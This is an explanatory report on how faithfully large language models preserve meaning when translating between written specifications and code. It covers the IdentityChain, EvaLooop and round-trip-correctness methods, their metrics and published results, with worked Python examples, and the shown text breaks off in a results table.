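# Self-consistency between written specifications and code in large language models

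## What it means for a specification and a program to agree

A large language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can use that ability to write a working program from a request in ordinary language, or to describe an existing program in words. A model that did both faithfully could translate text to code and back, or code to text and back, without changing the meaning, but models often change it. Researchers measure how well models preserve meaning in these translations, and people who depend on generated software need ways to check that a program does what its description says.

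### Specifications, programs and tests

A specification is a description, in ordinary language, of what a program must do. An implementation is the program that a person or a model writes to meet it. A specification can be a single sentence, as long as somebody can inspect it. Mughal and Bilal (2026) use this criterion in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies of how language models check software. They count a docstring (the short description that programmers put at the top of a function) as a specification, but not a notion of correct behaviour that exists only in a model's weights.

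A program's behaviour is the output it gives for each input. Two programs can look nothing alike and run at very different speeds but still have the same behaviour.

A test runs a program on one input and checks the output. The oracle is the part of the test that decides whether the output is right. Mughal and Bilal use the example of a function that recognizes leap years. Given 1900, the function returns "false", which is correct because a year divisible by 100 is not a leap year unless it is also divisible by 400. The oracle's rule can come from a written specification, another program, a person, or a model's training. The source limits how far anyone should trust the result. An oracle based on the current code will catch later changes to the code but never a bug that is already there. Just over half of the studies in the review judge outputs without a specification, so their checks cannot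 establish that a program agrees with its written specification.

In this report, generation means the step from text to code, and description means the step from code to text, which the literature also calls summarization or back-translation. A round trip consists of one generation step and one description step, in either order. It can begin and end with a specification, as in the IdentityChain framework from *Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2024). It can also begin and end with code, as in the "round-trip correctness" of *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024).

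### A round trip that changes the behaviour

Suppose that someone asks a model for a program with the words "return the second largest number in a list". The model writes this:

```python
def func(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

The `set` operation removes duplicates, and the rest of the line sorts what remains and takes the last item but one. For the list [5, 5, 3] the result is 3. Now the model gets this program, without the original request, and has to describe it. It answers: "return the second largest number in a list". In a fresh session it gets that description and writes a new program:

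```python
def func(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

This version sorts the list without removing anything, and for [5, 5, 3] it returns 5.

A reviewer who looked at each step separately would probably approve all of them, since both programs are sensible answers to the request and the description is true of the program it describes. The two texts match word for word, so a check that compared only texts would give this trip a perfect score. But the programs behave differently. The code with `set` counts repeated numbers only once, the description leaves that out, and the next program treats repeats differently. If the model had written "the second largest distinct value", the trip would very likely have preserved the behaviour.

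### Why agreement is hard to establish

The obvious remedy is to check whether the final program is equivalent to the original. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) defines two programs as equivalent if, for every input, they either both stop with the same output or both run forever. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs.

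No program can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. We can copy the program that removes duplicates and have the copy first run an unrelated program X, discard the result, and then remove duplicates as usual. The copy is equivalent to the original exactly when X eventually stops, so a general equivalence checker could determine, for any X, whether X stops. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in general. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

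This rules out a method that works for all programs, but particular cases can still be settled, and a single input is enough to show that two programs differ. For the two functions above, [5, 5, 3] is such an input. Miceli Barone and colleagues build a training game on this asymmetry. One model writes a variant of a program and an input on which the two differ, another model has to find such an input on its own, and running both programs shows whether each input works. An early version of their software checked whether the outputs were the same object in the computer's memory instead of comparing their values. It also accepted inputs that were invalid for the original program. As a result, some pairs in the training data were wrongly labeled as different, and once the researchers fixed the problem, an apparent gain of 4.6 percentage points on one benchmark disappeared.

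Showing that two programs agree is much harder, so in practice researchers use tests instead. Allamanis and colleagues do this because equivalence is hard to prove and well-developed software usually comes with tests already. But tests cover only some inputs. Both programs above return 7 for the list [4, 9, 7], and they agree on every other list of two or more numbers in which the largest appears only once. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per problem by Min and colleagues' count, and three tests on lists like these would not distinguish the two programs.

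Another difficulty is that equivalence is a relation between programs, while a specification is written in ordinary language, which leaves cases open. Better tests would not fix this. The request for the second largest number does not specify how to handle repeats, as in [5, 5], where the program that removes duplicates crashes and the program that only sorts returns 5.

### Wrong programs and ambiguous requests

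Whether one of the two programs is wrong depends on the specification, and people who write programming problems have dealt with repeated values in several ways. HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, includes a task that asks for the second *smallest* number. Its text, reproduced in *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2024), includes an example in which [1, 1] must give "None", so repeats do not count. *BeyondBench* (2025) instead uses a formula that defines the second maximum as the largest value strictly below the maximum, which for [5, 5, 3] is 3. A task from the LiveCodeBench collection, which appears in *IntentCoding* (2026), avoids the question by guaranteeing that all the numbers are distinct.

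Under a specification like HumanEval's, a program that only sorts the list and returns the second item is wrong. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024), a study of plausible but incorrect programs written by language models, includes such a program directly beneath a docstring that contains the [1, 1] example.

If a request is ambiguous, two programs can return different outputs for the same input without either being wrong. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a programming request as ambiguous if it has two plausible readings that require different outputs for at least one input. Loose wording that doesn't affect any output does not count. One of the paper's examples is a request to remove duplicate occurrences from a list while keeping the order. For [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], a programmer who keeps one copy of each number returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], and a programmer who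 drops every number that appears more than once returns [1, 3, 5].

The same researchers rewrote 1,304 programming tasks to make them ambiguous and asked models for five programs per request. On the tasks from HumanEval, pairs of programs by GPT-4 disagreed on at least one test 14% of the time when the request was clear and 28% of the time when it was ambiguous. For DeepSeek-V3 the figures were 7% and 17%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well do better. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt also fell by about 7 percentage points on average with ambiguous requests, but the clear and ambiguous versions of a task shared one set of tests, so a program that followed the other plausible reading counted as a failure.

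The models were also not good at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. When Yang and colleagues asked them whether a request was ambiguous, about half of the requests the models flagged were clear.

### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

Here, a model is self-consistent if it preserves the meaning of its own outputs over round trips. This differs from accuracy. Suppose the person who asked for the second largest number wanted 3 for [5, 5, 3]. Then the model's first program was right, so the model was accurate but not self-consistent. If the person wanted 5, the first program was wrong and the round trip happened to repair it, but the model still was not self-consistent, because the meaning changed. If the model had written the sorting program both times for a person who wanted 3, it would have been self-consistent and wrong. Min and colleagues point out that a model can pass by preserving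 the same error.

The last case is the most troublesome when using round trips to check correctness. If generation and description share a misreading, the round trip does not reveal the error. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), a proposal for keeping people's intentions and code aligned, seems right to treat a clean round trip as a sign of internal consistency only and to leave correctness to independent checks.

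"Self-consistency" also has an older and more common meaning. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used it for a method that samples many chains of reasoning for one question and takes the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses the term this way.

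Majority voting chooses an answer without translating between text and code. A model could write the sorting program 40 times out of 40, making the vote unanimous, and still describe that program too poorly for anyone to rebuild it from the description. From here on, "self-consistency" refers only to round trips between text and code.

### Where the round-trip idea comes from

The idea has two roots, and they encourage rather different expectations.

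One is machine translation, where people who cannot read the target language have long checked a translation by translating it back. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) raises several objections to this practice. When the result is bad, the user cannot tell which of the two translations failed. The result can also be good even though the outward translation is bad, as when one system turned "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese and then back into a perfect "tit for tat". Even two skilled human translators would not reproduce the original word for word. When Somers ran four texts through five free translation systems, the scores for the outward translation and for the round trip were essentially unrelated on BLEU, a measure of word overlap (a correlation of −0.04). A second measure gave a correlation of 0.61, which he still thought too weak to be useful.

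Later work is more favorable to the method. *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023) finds that round trips allow accurate evaluation of modern neural systems, and attributes the earlier failures to older systems that copied words without translating them. According to the summary of the evidence in *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of manuals for farm machinery, scores that compare meaning track human ratings well for whole systems but only weakly for single sentences. The same summary mentions an experiment with 52 users in which back-translation made people more confident without improving their translations. If code behaves similarly, average scores over many tasks could be a decent way to compare models, but one successful round trip would be weak evidence that a particular program is correct.

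(Researchers in machine translation also use "back-translation" for a way of producing artificial training data, as in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2015). That is a separate use of the word.)

The other root is software testing. Many programs come in pairs that undo each other, such as compressing and decompressing a file, so running one and then the other should return the original input. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule of this kind and a tool looks for inputs that break it. *The Encode/Decode invariant*, an article from the makers of the testing tool Hypothesis, works through an encoder that replaces runs of repeated characters with counts. After the writer deletes the line that resets the count, the tool finds that "110" comes back as "1100". Liu (2023) reports in *Exploring Round-trip Properties in Property-based Testing* that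 the method often needed fewer than 20 trials to expose a bug in a program that prints and re-reads code.

When Liu used a simpler generator of test inputs, it produced code with an empty variable name, which no parser could read, and the rule failed although there was no bug. She had to restrict the rule to inputs for which it made sense. A similar problem arises with language models, and Min and colleagues define self-consistency only for specifications that are valid and unambiguous. This keeps the definition clear, but it excludes the bare request for the second largest number and many other requests that real people make.

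### What depends on the agreement

People increasingly use models to write software that they could not write themselves. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Nasir U., 2026) reports that many of them cannot reliably validate the code they get. The model's description may be the only account of the program that such users can read, and if it omits how the program handles duplicates, it gives them no reason to ask.

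Models also work from their own output. In a coding agent, a system that carries out a programming job in many steps, the text or code from one step becomes the input to the next. In *EvaLooop*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini alternate between writing a program and describing it. The program had to check whether a list is a run of consecutive integers with no repeats. The first version was correct, but by the fifth loop the program no longer checked for duplicates and would accept a list like [1, 2, 2, 3]. Fang and colleagues regard the description that led to the faulty program as equivalent to the original request, but it does not mention duplicates. At least part of the loss therefore probably happened when the model described the code, as in the constructed example.

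Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, can have the same flaw when models help build them. Miceli Barone and colleagues observe that when a model generates problem statements, solutions and tests together, the tests often fail to match the statements in unusual cases. A model that follows the statement can then fail the test. The same risk exists in gg-bench, a set of games whose written rules and code both come from a language model. If the code allows a move that the rules forbid, a player that follows the rules can lose to one that breaks them.

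## Chains of round trips that start from a specification

A coding agent can work from its own output many times in a single job, so researchers have also studied repeated round trips. Min and colleagues built IdentityChain to do this, and Fang and colleagues built EvaLooop (published in 2025, revised in 2026). In both frameworks, a model writes a program from a specification, describes that program, writes a new program from the description, and repeats the process. If the first program is wrong, IdentityChain continues the chain but EvaLooop stops, so their scores measure different things.

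### The definitions behind IdentityChain

Min and colleagues write nl₀ for the starting specification (in natural language) and pl₀ for the program that the model writes from it (in a programming language). The model then describes pl₀ in a new text, nl₁, and writes pl₁ from nl₁ alone. Repeating these two steps gives a chain:

nl₀ → pl₀ → nl₁ → pl₁ → nl₂ → pl₂ → …

To express what should stay the same along the chain, they assume a function called sem that gives every program and every specification exactly one meaning. Both kinds of meaning come from the same set, so a specification and a program can have the same meaning. They leave open what a meaning is, but in practice they consider only behaviour, not qualities such as security and readability.

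A model is self-consistent with respect to nl₀ if, for every i from 0 upward,

sem(plᵢ) = sem(nlᵢ₊₁) = sem(plᵢ₊₁)

The left equation requires the description to be faithful to the program, and the right one requires the new program to be faithful to the description. The earliest objects in the condition are pl₀, nl₁ and pl₁. It does not include the starting specification nl₀, so a wrong first program does not count against the model.

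Strong self-consistency also requires sem(nl₀) = sem(pl₀), so the first program must be correct. A model that meets either definition preserves the meaning of pl₀ through any number of translations. The framework takes its name from the identity operation in mathematics, which changes nothing.

The weaker definition is not enough for judging a model. A model could answer every request with the same program, such as one that always returns 0, and describe that program correctly. It would be self-consistent for every specification but useless for nearly all of them. Min and colleagues use a similar case to show that it matters where the chain starts. This model would do perfectly on chains that start from specifications, but we can't tell from them how it would handle a program that somebody else wrote.

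Because sem allows only one meaning per text, every description the model writes along the chain must also be unambiguous. Nothing guarantees this, so a practical test has to handle ambiguous descriptions.

### From the definition to a score

Nobody can run an infinite chain or try every specification. Min and colleagues therefore fix a number of round trips, n, and a set of m specifications. Each specification gets a 1 if all the required equalities hold for n round trips and a 0 if any of them fails. The self-consistency score SCₙ is the share of specifications with a 1:

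SCₙ = (number of specifications for which the model is self-consistent within n round trips) / m

The strong score, SSCₙ, counts only those for which the first program was also right. With no round trips, SSC₀ is pass@1, the share of tasks for which the first program passes all the tests. The official software reports both scores after every step, according to its page, *IdentityChain*, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

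The remaining problem is how to check the equalities. People could do it, but not for thousands of programs. Automatic measures usually compare a description with a reference text, and none exists here. The original specification, nl₀, cannot serve as the reference, because if pl₀ is wrong, a faithful description of it has to differ from nl₀.

Min and colleagues therefore leave the text out of the comparison and check only whether plᵢ and plᵢ₊₁ behave alike. They argue that if a model describes a program wrongly, the program it writes from that description is very unlikely to match the original. This argument is reasonable for a description that is plainly false, but less so for one that leaves something out. A model that tends to remove duplicates could write the version with `set`, describe it without mentioning duplicates, and then use `set` again because of the same tendency. The two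 programs would match, so the chain would count as self-consistent even though another programmer could not rebuild the program from the description.

### Comparing outputs instead of passes and failures

The simplest way to compare two programs with a test suite is to see whether both pass or both fail. Min and colleagues call this the pass/fail match. It works badly when both programs fail, because they may fail for unrelated reasons.

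The two programs for the second largest number illustrate this. Suppose the specification follows HumanEval's convention, so that repeats do not count and the program must return "None" if there is no second distinct value. Four tests give these results:

| Input | Required output | Program with `set` | Program without `set` | Same output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 9, 7] | 7 | 7 | 7 | yes |
| [1, 2] | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
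| [5, 5, 3] | 3 | 3 | 5 | no |
| [5, 5] | None | crashes | 5 | no |

Both programs fail the suite, since neither returns "None" for [5, 5]. They therefore count as equivalent under the pass/fail match, although they behave differently on half the inputs.

The alternative is the test output match, or TOM. It compares what the two programs actually return:

TOM = (number of tests on which the outputs match) / (total number of tests)

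Here TOM is 2/4, or 50%. TOM doesn't use the required outputs, so it works equally well for right and wrong programs. If a program crashes, TOM compares the full error message, not just the error type. This can distinguish crashes with different causes, but it can also be too strict. In Python, one program might stop with "list index out of range" and another with "tuple index out of range", and few users would care about the difference.

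Min and colleagues are not entirely clear about how this percentage becomes the yes-or-no verdict that SCₙ needs. According to the caption of their framework overview, the test outputs must match at every step, so TOM has to be 100% each time. Elsewhere they describe SC₁ as the average of the TOM scores, which would give partial credit to a pair of programs that agree on half of the tests. The published scores support the strict reading, because they correspond to whole numbers of problems out of the 163 in the HumanEval experiment, and averages of percentages would rarely do that. GPT-4's SC₁ of 84.0%, for example, is 137 out of 163.

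Under the strict rule, a mismatch on one test breaks the chain, so the same model looks less consistent when the test suite is larger. HumanEvalPlus, which extends HumanEval with more tests, averaged 16.5 tests per problem in the version used here, while MBPP averaged about three. Scores on the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

Min and colleagues also compared their measure, TOM, with human judgements of whether the meaning had stayed the same. TOM matched those judgements better than the alternatives, including BLEU, but its correlations with them were only about 0.46 to 0.50, which is too weak to settle whether a particular description is faithful.

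*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tests whether a model can invert an operation exactly. Requiring exact recovery of the original gives a sharper criterion, because it avoids judging whether two different programs mean the same thing. However, the test works within program execution and involves no description in ordinary language, so it cannot replace IdentityChain for checking whether a model describes a program faithfully.

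### Repeated programs and revealing names

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable one, so the same input should always give the same output. IdentityChain uses this to save computation. If pl₃ matches pl₂ character for character, the model will repeat the same description and program indefinitely, so the framework can stop and count the remaining steps as consistent. It can also do this when a description repeats exactly.

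Such a repetition guarantees only that nothing will change from that point on. If the meaning changed in an earlier round trip, the chain still counts as a failure with respect to nl₀. The guarantee was also weaker for some models. OpenAI's models did not offer true greedy decoding, so Min and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of token choice, to 0 as the nearest substitute. For Google's Gemini they used 0.2 because its filters sometimes blocked the response. When they repeated the experiment at several temperatures, the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

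Another precaution is to give functions neutral names. Problems in HumanEval and MBPP come with names like `has_close_elements`, which indicate what the code should do. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 wrote an incorrect program under such a name, then described what the name suggested instead of what the code did. The next program therefore behaved differently, which made the model look inconsistent. With the neutral name `func`, GPT-3.5 described the incorrect code correctly, and the next program behaved like the first.

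IdentityChain therefore replaces the function's name with `func` everywhere except in the first generation step. This also prevents the opposite error, in which the model could get credit for an incomplete description because the name supplied a requirement that the description left out.

### Accuracy and self-consistency in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Min and colleagues ran five round trips on HumanEvalPlus and on 257 manually checked problems from MBPP. They count eleven models, although their main table has thirteen rows. The models included open models from the StarCoder and Code Llama families, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and versions of GPT-4. All of them are now several generations old, but the figures are still useful because they show how accuracy and self-consistency can diverge.

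On HumanEvalPlus, the two OpenAI models had these scores:

| Model | Pass@1 | SSC₅ | SC₁ | SC₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 63.8% | 84.0% | 76.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8% | 40.5% | 56.4% | 50.3% |

When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote programs from somebody else's specifications, their pass@1 scores differed by only three percentage points, or five problems out of 163. The gap was much larger after five round trips, in which the models worked from their own specifications. GPT-4 still had a correct program for 104 problems, compared with 66 for GPT-3.5.

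The same scores make it possible to sort the 163 problems into four groups:

| First program | Chain of five round trips | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Consistent | 104 | 66 |
| Right | Not consistent | 18 | 51 |
| Wrong | Consistent | 20 | 16 |
| Wrong | Not consistent | 21 | 30 |

The 20 problems on which GPT-4 was wrong but consistent matter most to anyone using a round trip as a check. GPT-4 completed 124 clean chains, and in 16% of them it preserved a wrong program. For GPT-3.5 the proportion was about 20%. A clean chain raises the chance that the program is right only modestly, from 75% to 84% for GPT-4.

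A broken chain is also hard to interpret. GPT-4 was inconsistent on 39 problems, but it had solved 18 of them correctly at the first attempt. For GPT-3.5, 51 of the 81 broken chains began with a correct program. A user who discarded every program whose chain broke would have lost many correct ones.

Accuracy and self-consistency are still related. GPT-4 stayed consistent on 85% of the problems it had solved and on 49% of the others. Correct programs may be easier to describe, or the problems a model can solve may be easier overall. These figures fit either explanation.

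Min and colleagues report that the scores of all models fell as the chains got longer. This is partly a result of the definition, since a broken chain stays broken and SCₙ therefore cannot rise with n. But most of the breaks came on the first round trip. GPT-4's chains broke on 26 problems in the first trip and on only 13 more in the next four, while the counts for GPT-3.5 were 71 and 10. Chains that stayed intact through the first trip had a good chance of staying intact through the rest. One plausible reason is that after one trip the program already reflects how the model interprets a specification it wrote itself, so there is less left to change.

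The declines varied widely between models. In the worst case, SSC₅ was 78.0% lower than pass@1, and SC₅ was 43.8% lower than SC₁. Both figures are relative, so a drop from 50% to 11% would be a 78% decline.

### A loop that stops at the first failure

Fang and colleagues came to chains through a different problem, how to measure robustness. A robust model keeps working when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Researchers usually test this by rewriting the prompt, for instance in capital letters or with extra instructions, and counting how many more tasks the model fails, but the results depend heavily on which rewrite they choose. The score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter coding model fell from 64.6% to 1.1% when the prompt had labelled parts, but hardly changed when the prompt was wordier. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored about the same with the labels but fell from 76.2%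 to 54.5% with the wordier prompt, so it is difficult to say which model is more robust.

In EvaLooop, the model itself changes the specification. It writes a program from the original specification, and the framework runs the tests. If the program passes, the model describes it, and that description becomes the specification for the next loop. The process ends when a program fails a test or after ten loops. The first loop uses the original specification, so a task that lasts ten loops involves ten correct programs and nine round trips.

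The tests come from MBPP Plus, which has about 35 times as many tests as the original MBPP, so they are more likely to detect a change in behaviour. However, EvaLooop's handling of names seems less careful. In Fang and colleagues' printed example, the prompt for the fifth loop still contains the original function name, `check_Consecutive`, and a sample test with its expected result. Both give the model information that does not depend on how well it described the code.

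IdentityChain allows chains of any length. Its main experiment used five round trips, and the software documented on PyPI reports results for each step. Fang and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a single round trip when they contrast it with their own repeated loops.

They also object that IdentityChain rewards a model for making the same mistake twice. In their example, a model attempted an MBPP task to find the element that appears only once in a sorted list. It wrote two binary searches that both fail when several elements appear once. The programs agree, so IdentityChain would treat the model as self-consistent, while EvaLooop would stop at the first program.

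That is true of SC, which ignores correctness by design. SSC would give the model a zero for this task if the tests exposed the mistake, and EvaLooop also relies on the tests to expose it. The share of tasks that survive k loops in EvaLooop is the same quantity as SSCₖ₋₁, measured on another benchmark, so EvaLooop measures strong self-consistency over a longer chain. It does not show what a model does with its own wrong programs, such as the 20 that GPT-4 preserved through all five trips.

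### What the ASL score measures

EvaLooop summarizes a model's performance in a number called Average Sustainable Loops, or ASL. The name suggests the average number of loops that a task survives, and Fang and colleagues describe it as a mean number of loops. Their formula computes something else:

ASL = (n₁ · 1² · s₁ + n₂ · 2² · s₂ + … + n_M · M² · s_M) / (M · T)

M is the maximum number of loops (10), and T is the number of tasks. nᵢ is the number of tasks that last exactly i loops, and sᵢ is their average similarity score, between 0 and 1.

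The similarity score reflects how much the specification changed just before the failure. Every successful loop except the last gets a similarity of 1. For the last successful loop, a judge (here GPT-4 Turbo) compares the specification that led to a correct program with the next one, which led to a failure. The judge also receives both programs. A task's similarity is the average over its loops, and a task that completes all ten loops gets a 1 for every loop.

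Take four tasks, of which two last 10 loops, one lasts 5 and one fails immediately. Suppose the judge gives a similarity of 0.5 for the task that fails after 5 loops. Its average similarity is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9. The contributions are:

- the two tasks that last 10 loops: 2 × 10² × 1 = 200
- the task that lasts 5 loops: 1 × 5² × 0.9 = 22.5
- the task that fails immediately: 0

The sum is 222.5. Dividing by M · T = 10 × 4 = 40 gives an ASL of 5.56. The actual mean number of loops is (10 + 10 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 6.25.

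The difference comes mainly from the square. A task that lasts 10 loops adds 10 points before the division by the number of tasks, but one that lasts 5 loops adds at most 2.5. ASL is therefore never higher than the mean number of loops, and for the same mean, it is higher for models that tend to either complete a task or fail it at once. Suppose one model fails every task after 5 loops, and another completes half of its tasks and fails the other half at once. Both last 5 loops on average, but the first has an ASL of at most 2.5 and the second has an ASL of 5.

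Fang and colleagues chose the square because they think long survival indicates deeper understanding. This may suit someone choosing a model for long jobs, but the plain mean could work just as well for other purposes.

The similarity score affects the ASL much less than its place in the formula suggests. Only a task's last loop can have a value below 1, so a task that lasts 5 loops has an average similarity of at least 0.8. In the example, changing the judge's verdict from 0 to 1 would raise the ASL only from 5.50 to 5.63. The judge's errors therefore have little effect on the ASL. Three software engineering experts reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 92% of them, but they had seen its scores first, which tends to encourage agreement.

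### Results for 96 models

Fang and colleagues ran EvaLooop on 96 models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Pass rates fell by 2.65 to 47.62 percentage points within ten loops. Claude Opus 4 had the highest ASL, 7.786, followed by Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 with 7.689. A small DeepSeek coding model had the lowest, 1.107.

When they compared this ranking with one based on pass@1, 88 of the 96 models had a different place (their conclusion gives 85). The average shift was 6.9 places, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout dropped by 29. They conclude that initial programming ability does not correlate with robustness, but their figures suggest that it does. In more than nine out of ten pairs of models, the model with the better pass@1 also had the better ASL. Because the list has 96 models, many with similar scores, a small change in score is enough to move a model several places.

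Some correlation is unavoidable, since a task that fails immediately adds nothing to the ASL. A model that solves 80% of the tasks at the first attempt cannot score above 8. Dividing a model's ASL by this ceiling gives a better idea of how well it keeps what it has got right. Fang and colleagues do not report this ratio, but it follows from the pass rates that they give for some of the models:

| Model | Pass@1 | ASL | ASL as a share of its ceiling |
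|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 78.9% | 7.689 | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.7% | 7.355 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 7.039 | 92% |
| o3-mini | 81.5% | 7.456 | 91% |
| o4-mini | 81.8% | 7.317 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.6% | 2.640 | 45% |

OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini solved more tasks at first than the Qwen model but lost more of them later. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o solved the same number at first, but GPT-4.1 lost fewer later. These differences are real but small. The strong models differ much more from Llama-3.1-8B, which solved more than half of the tasks at first and then lost most of its possible score.

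Size alone did not explain the results. Llama-3.1-405B came 28th, behind Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in 13th place. Several open models that write out their reasoning before they answer did very badly. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 2.092, while the ordinary version of the same model scored 5.986. There is a similar gap between the reasoning and ordinary versions of ByteDance's Seed-Coder-8B. OpenAI's reasoning models did well, so reasoning itself is probably not the problem. One possible cause is the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, which a model could use up on its reasoning before it reaches the code.

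Small differences at the top of the ranking mean little. When Fang and colleagues repeated the test on 13 models with five other prompts for the description step, the Qwen model's score ranged from 7.553 to 7.710. That spread of 0.157 points is larger than the 0.097 points that separate it from Claude Opus 4.

For smaller models, the choice of prompt could change the score greatly. OpenCoder-8B fell from 6.490 to 2.913 with one of the prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.640 to 5.189 with another. The rank correlation between the original order and the average over the five prompts was still 0.951, where 1 would mean an identical order, but averaging hides such swings. EvaLooop therefore depends more on outside choices than its designers suggest, because researchers still write the prompt that tells the model how to write its specifications.

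Randomness in the models' answers mattered less. At temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.974. Most scores changed little, although some of the smaller models lost a point or more at the highest temperature.

There appear to be no published EvaLooop scores for models released in 2026. Fang and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard, but the newest models named in their paper, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. They used those models in an analysis of failures and left them out of the main ranking. These results therefore don't show how much meaning current models lose over ten loops, or whether MBPP Plus, with its short, self-contained Python tasks, would still distinguish between the best models.

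### Translating from one programming language to another

The same method works with other pairs of tasks, as long as each task can take the other's output as input and both are meant to preserve meaning. Making a program faster would not qualify, because nothing determines how to recover the slower version.

Fang and colleagues tried a chain with no descriptions. The model translates a Python program into PHP, then into Ruby, JavaScript and Perl, and finally back into Python, with tests after each translation. The similarity score is left out of the ASL formula because there are no specifications to compare. Among 16 models, pass rates fell by 32.00% to 54.13% compared with initial performance. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had the highest ASL, 2.89, and Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest, 1.29.

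These scores are not comparable with those from the main experiment. Each translation counts as a loop, so if the chain ends after its five translations, the highest possible ASL is 5. The falls in score also do not show that models lose more meaning between programming languages than between code and text, because the tests cannot distinguish misunderstanding a program from writing a language poorly. A model that writes poor Perl will fail at the fourth translation even if it has understood the program.

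## Round trips that start from existing code

IdentityChain and EvaLooop start from specifications with tests, which someone has to write for every new kind of task. Working software usually has tests already but rarely has a specification for every function, let alone every few lines. Allamanis and colleagues therefore start from the code. Their measure, round-trip correctness (RTC), is the share of attempts in which a model describes existing code and then successfully rebuilds it from the description.

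### From a deleted region to a score

For a region of code in a file, typically a few lines, the procedure is:

1. The model describes the region in ordinary language. It can also see the code around it.
2. A script deletes the region and leaves the description in its place as a "TODO" comment.
3. The model writes new code for the gap. It sees the description and the surrounding code, but not the original region.
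4. The script runs the project's tests. The attempt scores 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

A model can describe the same code in many ways, and it can write many programs from one description. The score for a region x is therefore an average over everything the model might produce:

RTC(x) = E_y [ E_x̂ [ sim(x̂, x) ] ], where y ~ M(x) and x̂ ~ M⁻¹(y)

M is the description step, y is a description, M⁻¹ is the generation step and x̂ is the new code. E is an average weighted by the probability of each output. The function sim measures how well the new code matches the old, here by the result of the tests. Generation is not guaranteed to undo description, despite the notation M⁻¹, and RTC measures how often it does.

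Nobody can average over all possible texts, so Allamanis and colleagues estimate the score from N_f descriptions and N_b programs for each description:

RTC(x) ≈ (1 / (N_f · N_b)) · Σ_y Σ_x̂ sim(x̂, x)

They used three descriptions per region and one program per description. They set the temperature to 0.8 for the descriptions, to get some variety, and to 0.1 for the code, so that the model would write something close to its most probable program. They limited each description to 128 characters so that wordy models would not have an advantage.

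Take a function that returns the runner-up's score in a game:

```python
def runner_up(scores):
    ranked_scores = sorted(set(scores))
    return ranked_scores[-2]
```

Suppose that the region is the middle line and that one of the tests requires 3 for the list [5, 5, 3]. The model writes three descriptions and one new line of code from each:

| Description | New code | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the scores in ascending order | `ranked_scores = sorted(scores)` | fail |
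| Remove duplicate scores and sort the rest | `ranked_scores = sorted(set(scores))` | pass |
| Rank the scores from lowest to highest | `ranked_scores = sorted(scores)` | fail |

The estimate for this region is (0 + 1 + 0) / (3 · 1), or 1/3. With three samples, a region can only score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but a model's overall score varies much less because it is the mean over many regions. When Allamanis and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the standard deviation was 1.11 percentage points.

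### What the description adds

In step 3 the model also sees the rest of the function, which can reveal the answer. If the programmer had named the variable `distinct_scores`, the last line would be `return distinct_scores[-2]`, and the model could probably guess that it had to remove duplicates. All three descriptions might then lead to passing code, even though two of them don't mention duplicates.

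To measure this effect, Allamanis and colleagues replace the description with an uninformative comment, ε, which reads "TODO: Implement." They call the difference in score the lift:

L(x) = RTC(x) − E_x̂ [ sim(x̂, x) ], where x̂ ~ M⁻¹(ε)

With the original variable name, a model without a description would probably just sort the scores and fail, so the lift would be 1/3 − 0 = 1/3. With the more revealing name, the model might pass every time, with or without a description, and the lift would be 1 − 1 = 0. A lift near zero can mean that the descriptions are useless or that the code is easy to guess. A negative lift suggests that the descriptions mislead the model.

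For HumanEval, Allamanis and colleagues removed the docstrings and started from the reference solutions. The model had to describe each function's body and then rebuild it, with the function's name and parameters still visible. They report RTC and lift, and subtracting lift from RTC gives the score without a description. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, that is 34.8 − 19.6 = 15.2%, or about 25 of the 164 problems.

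| Model | Pass@1 | RTC | Lift | Score without a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | −0.2 | 8.5% |
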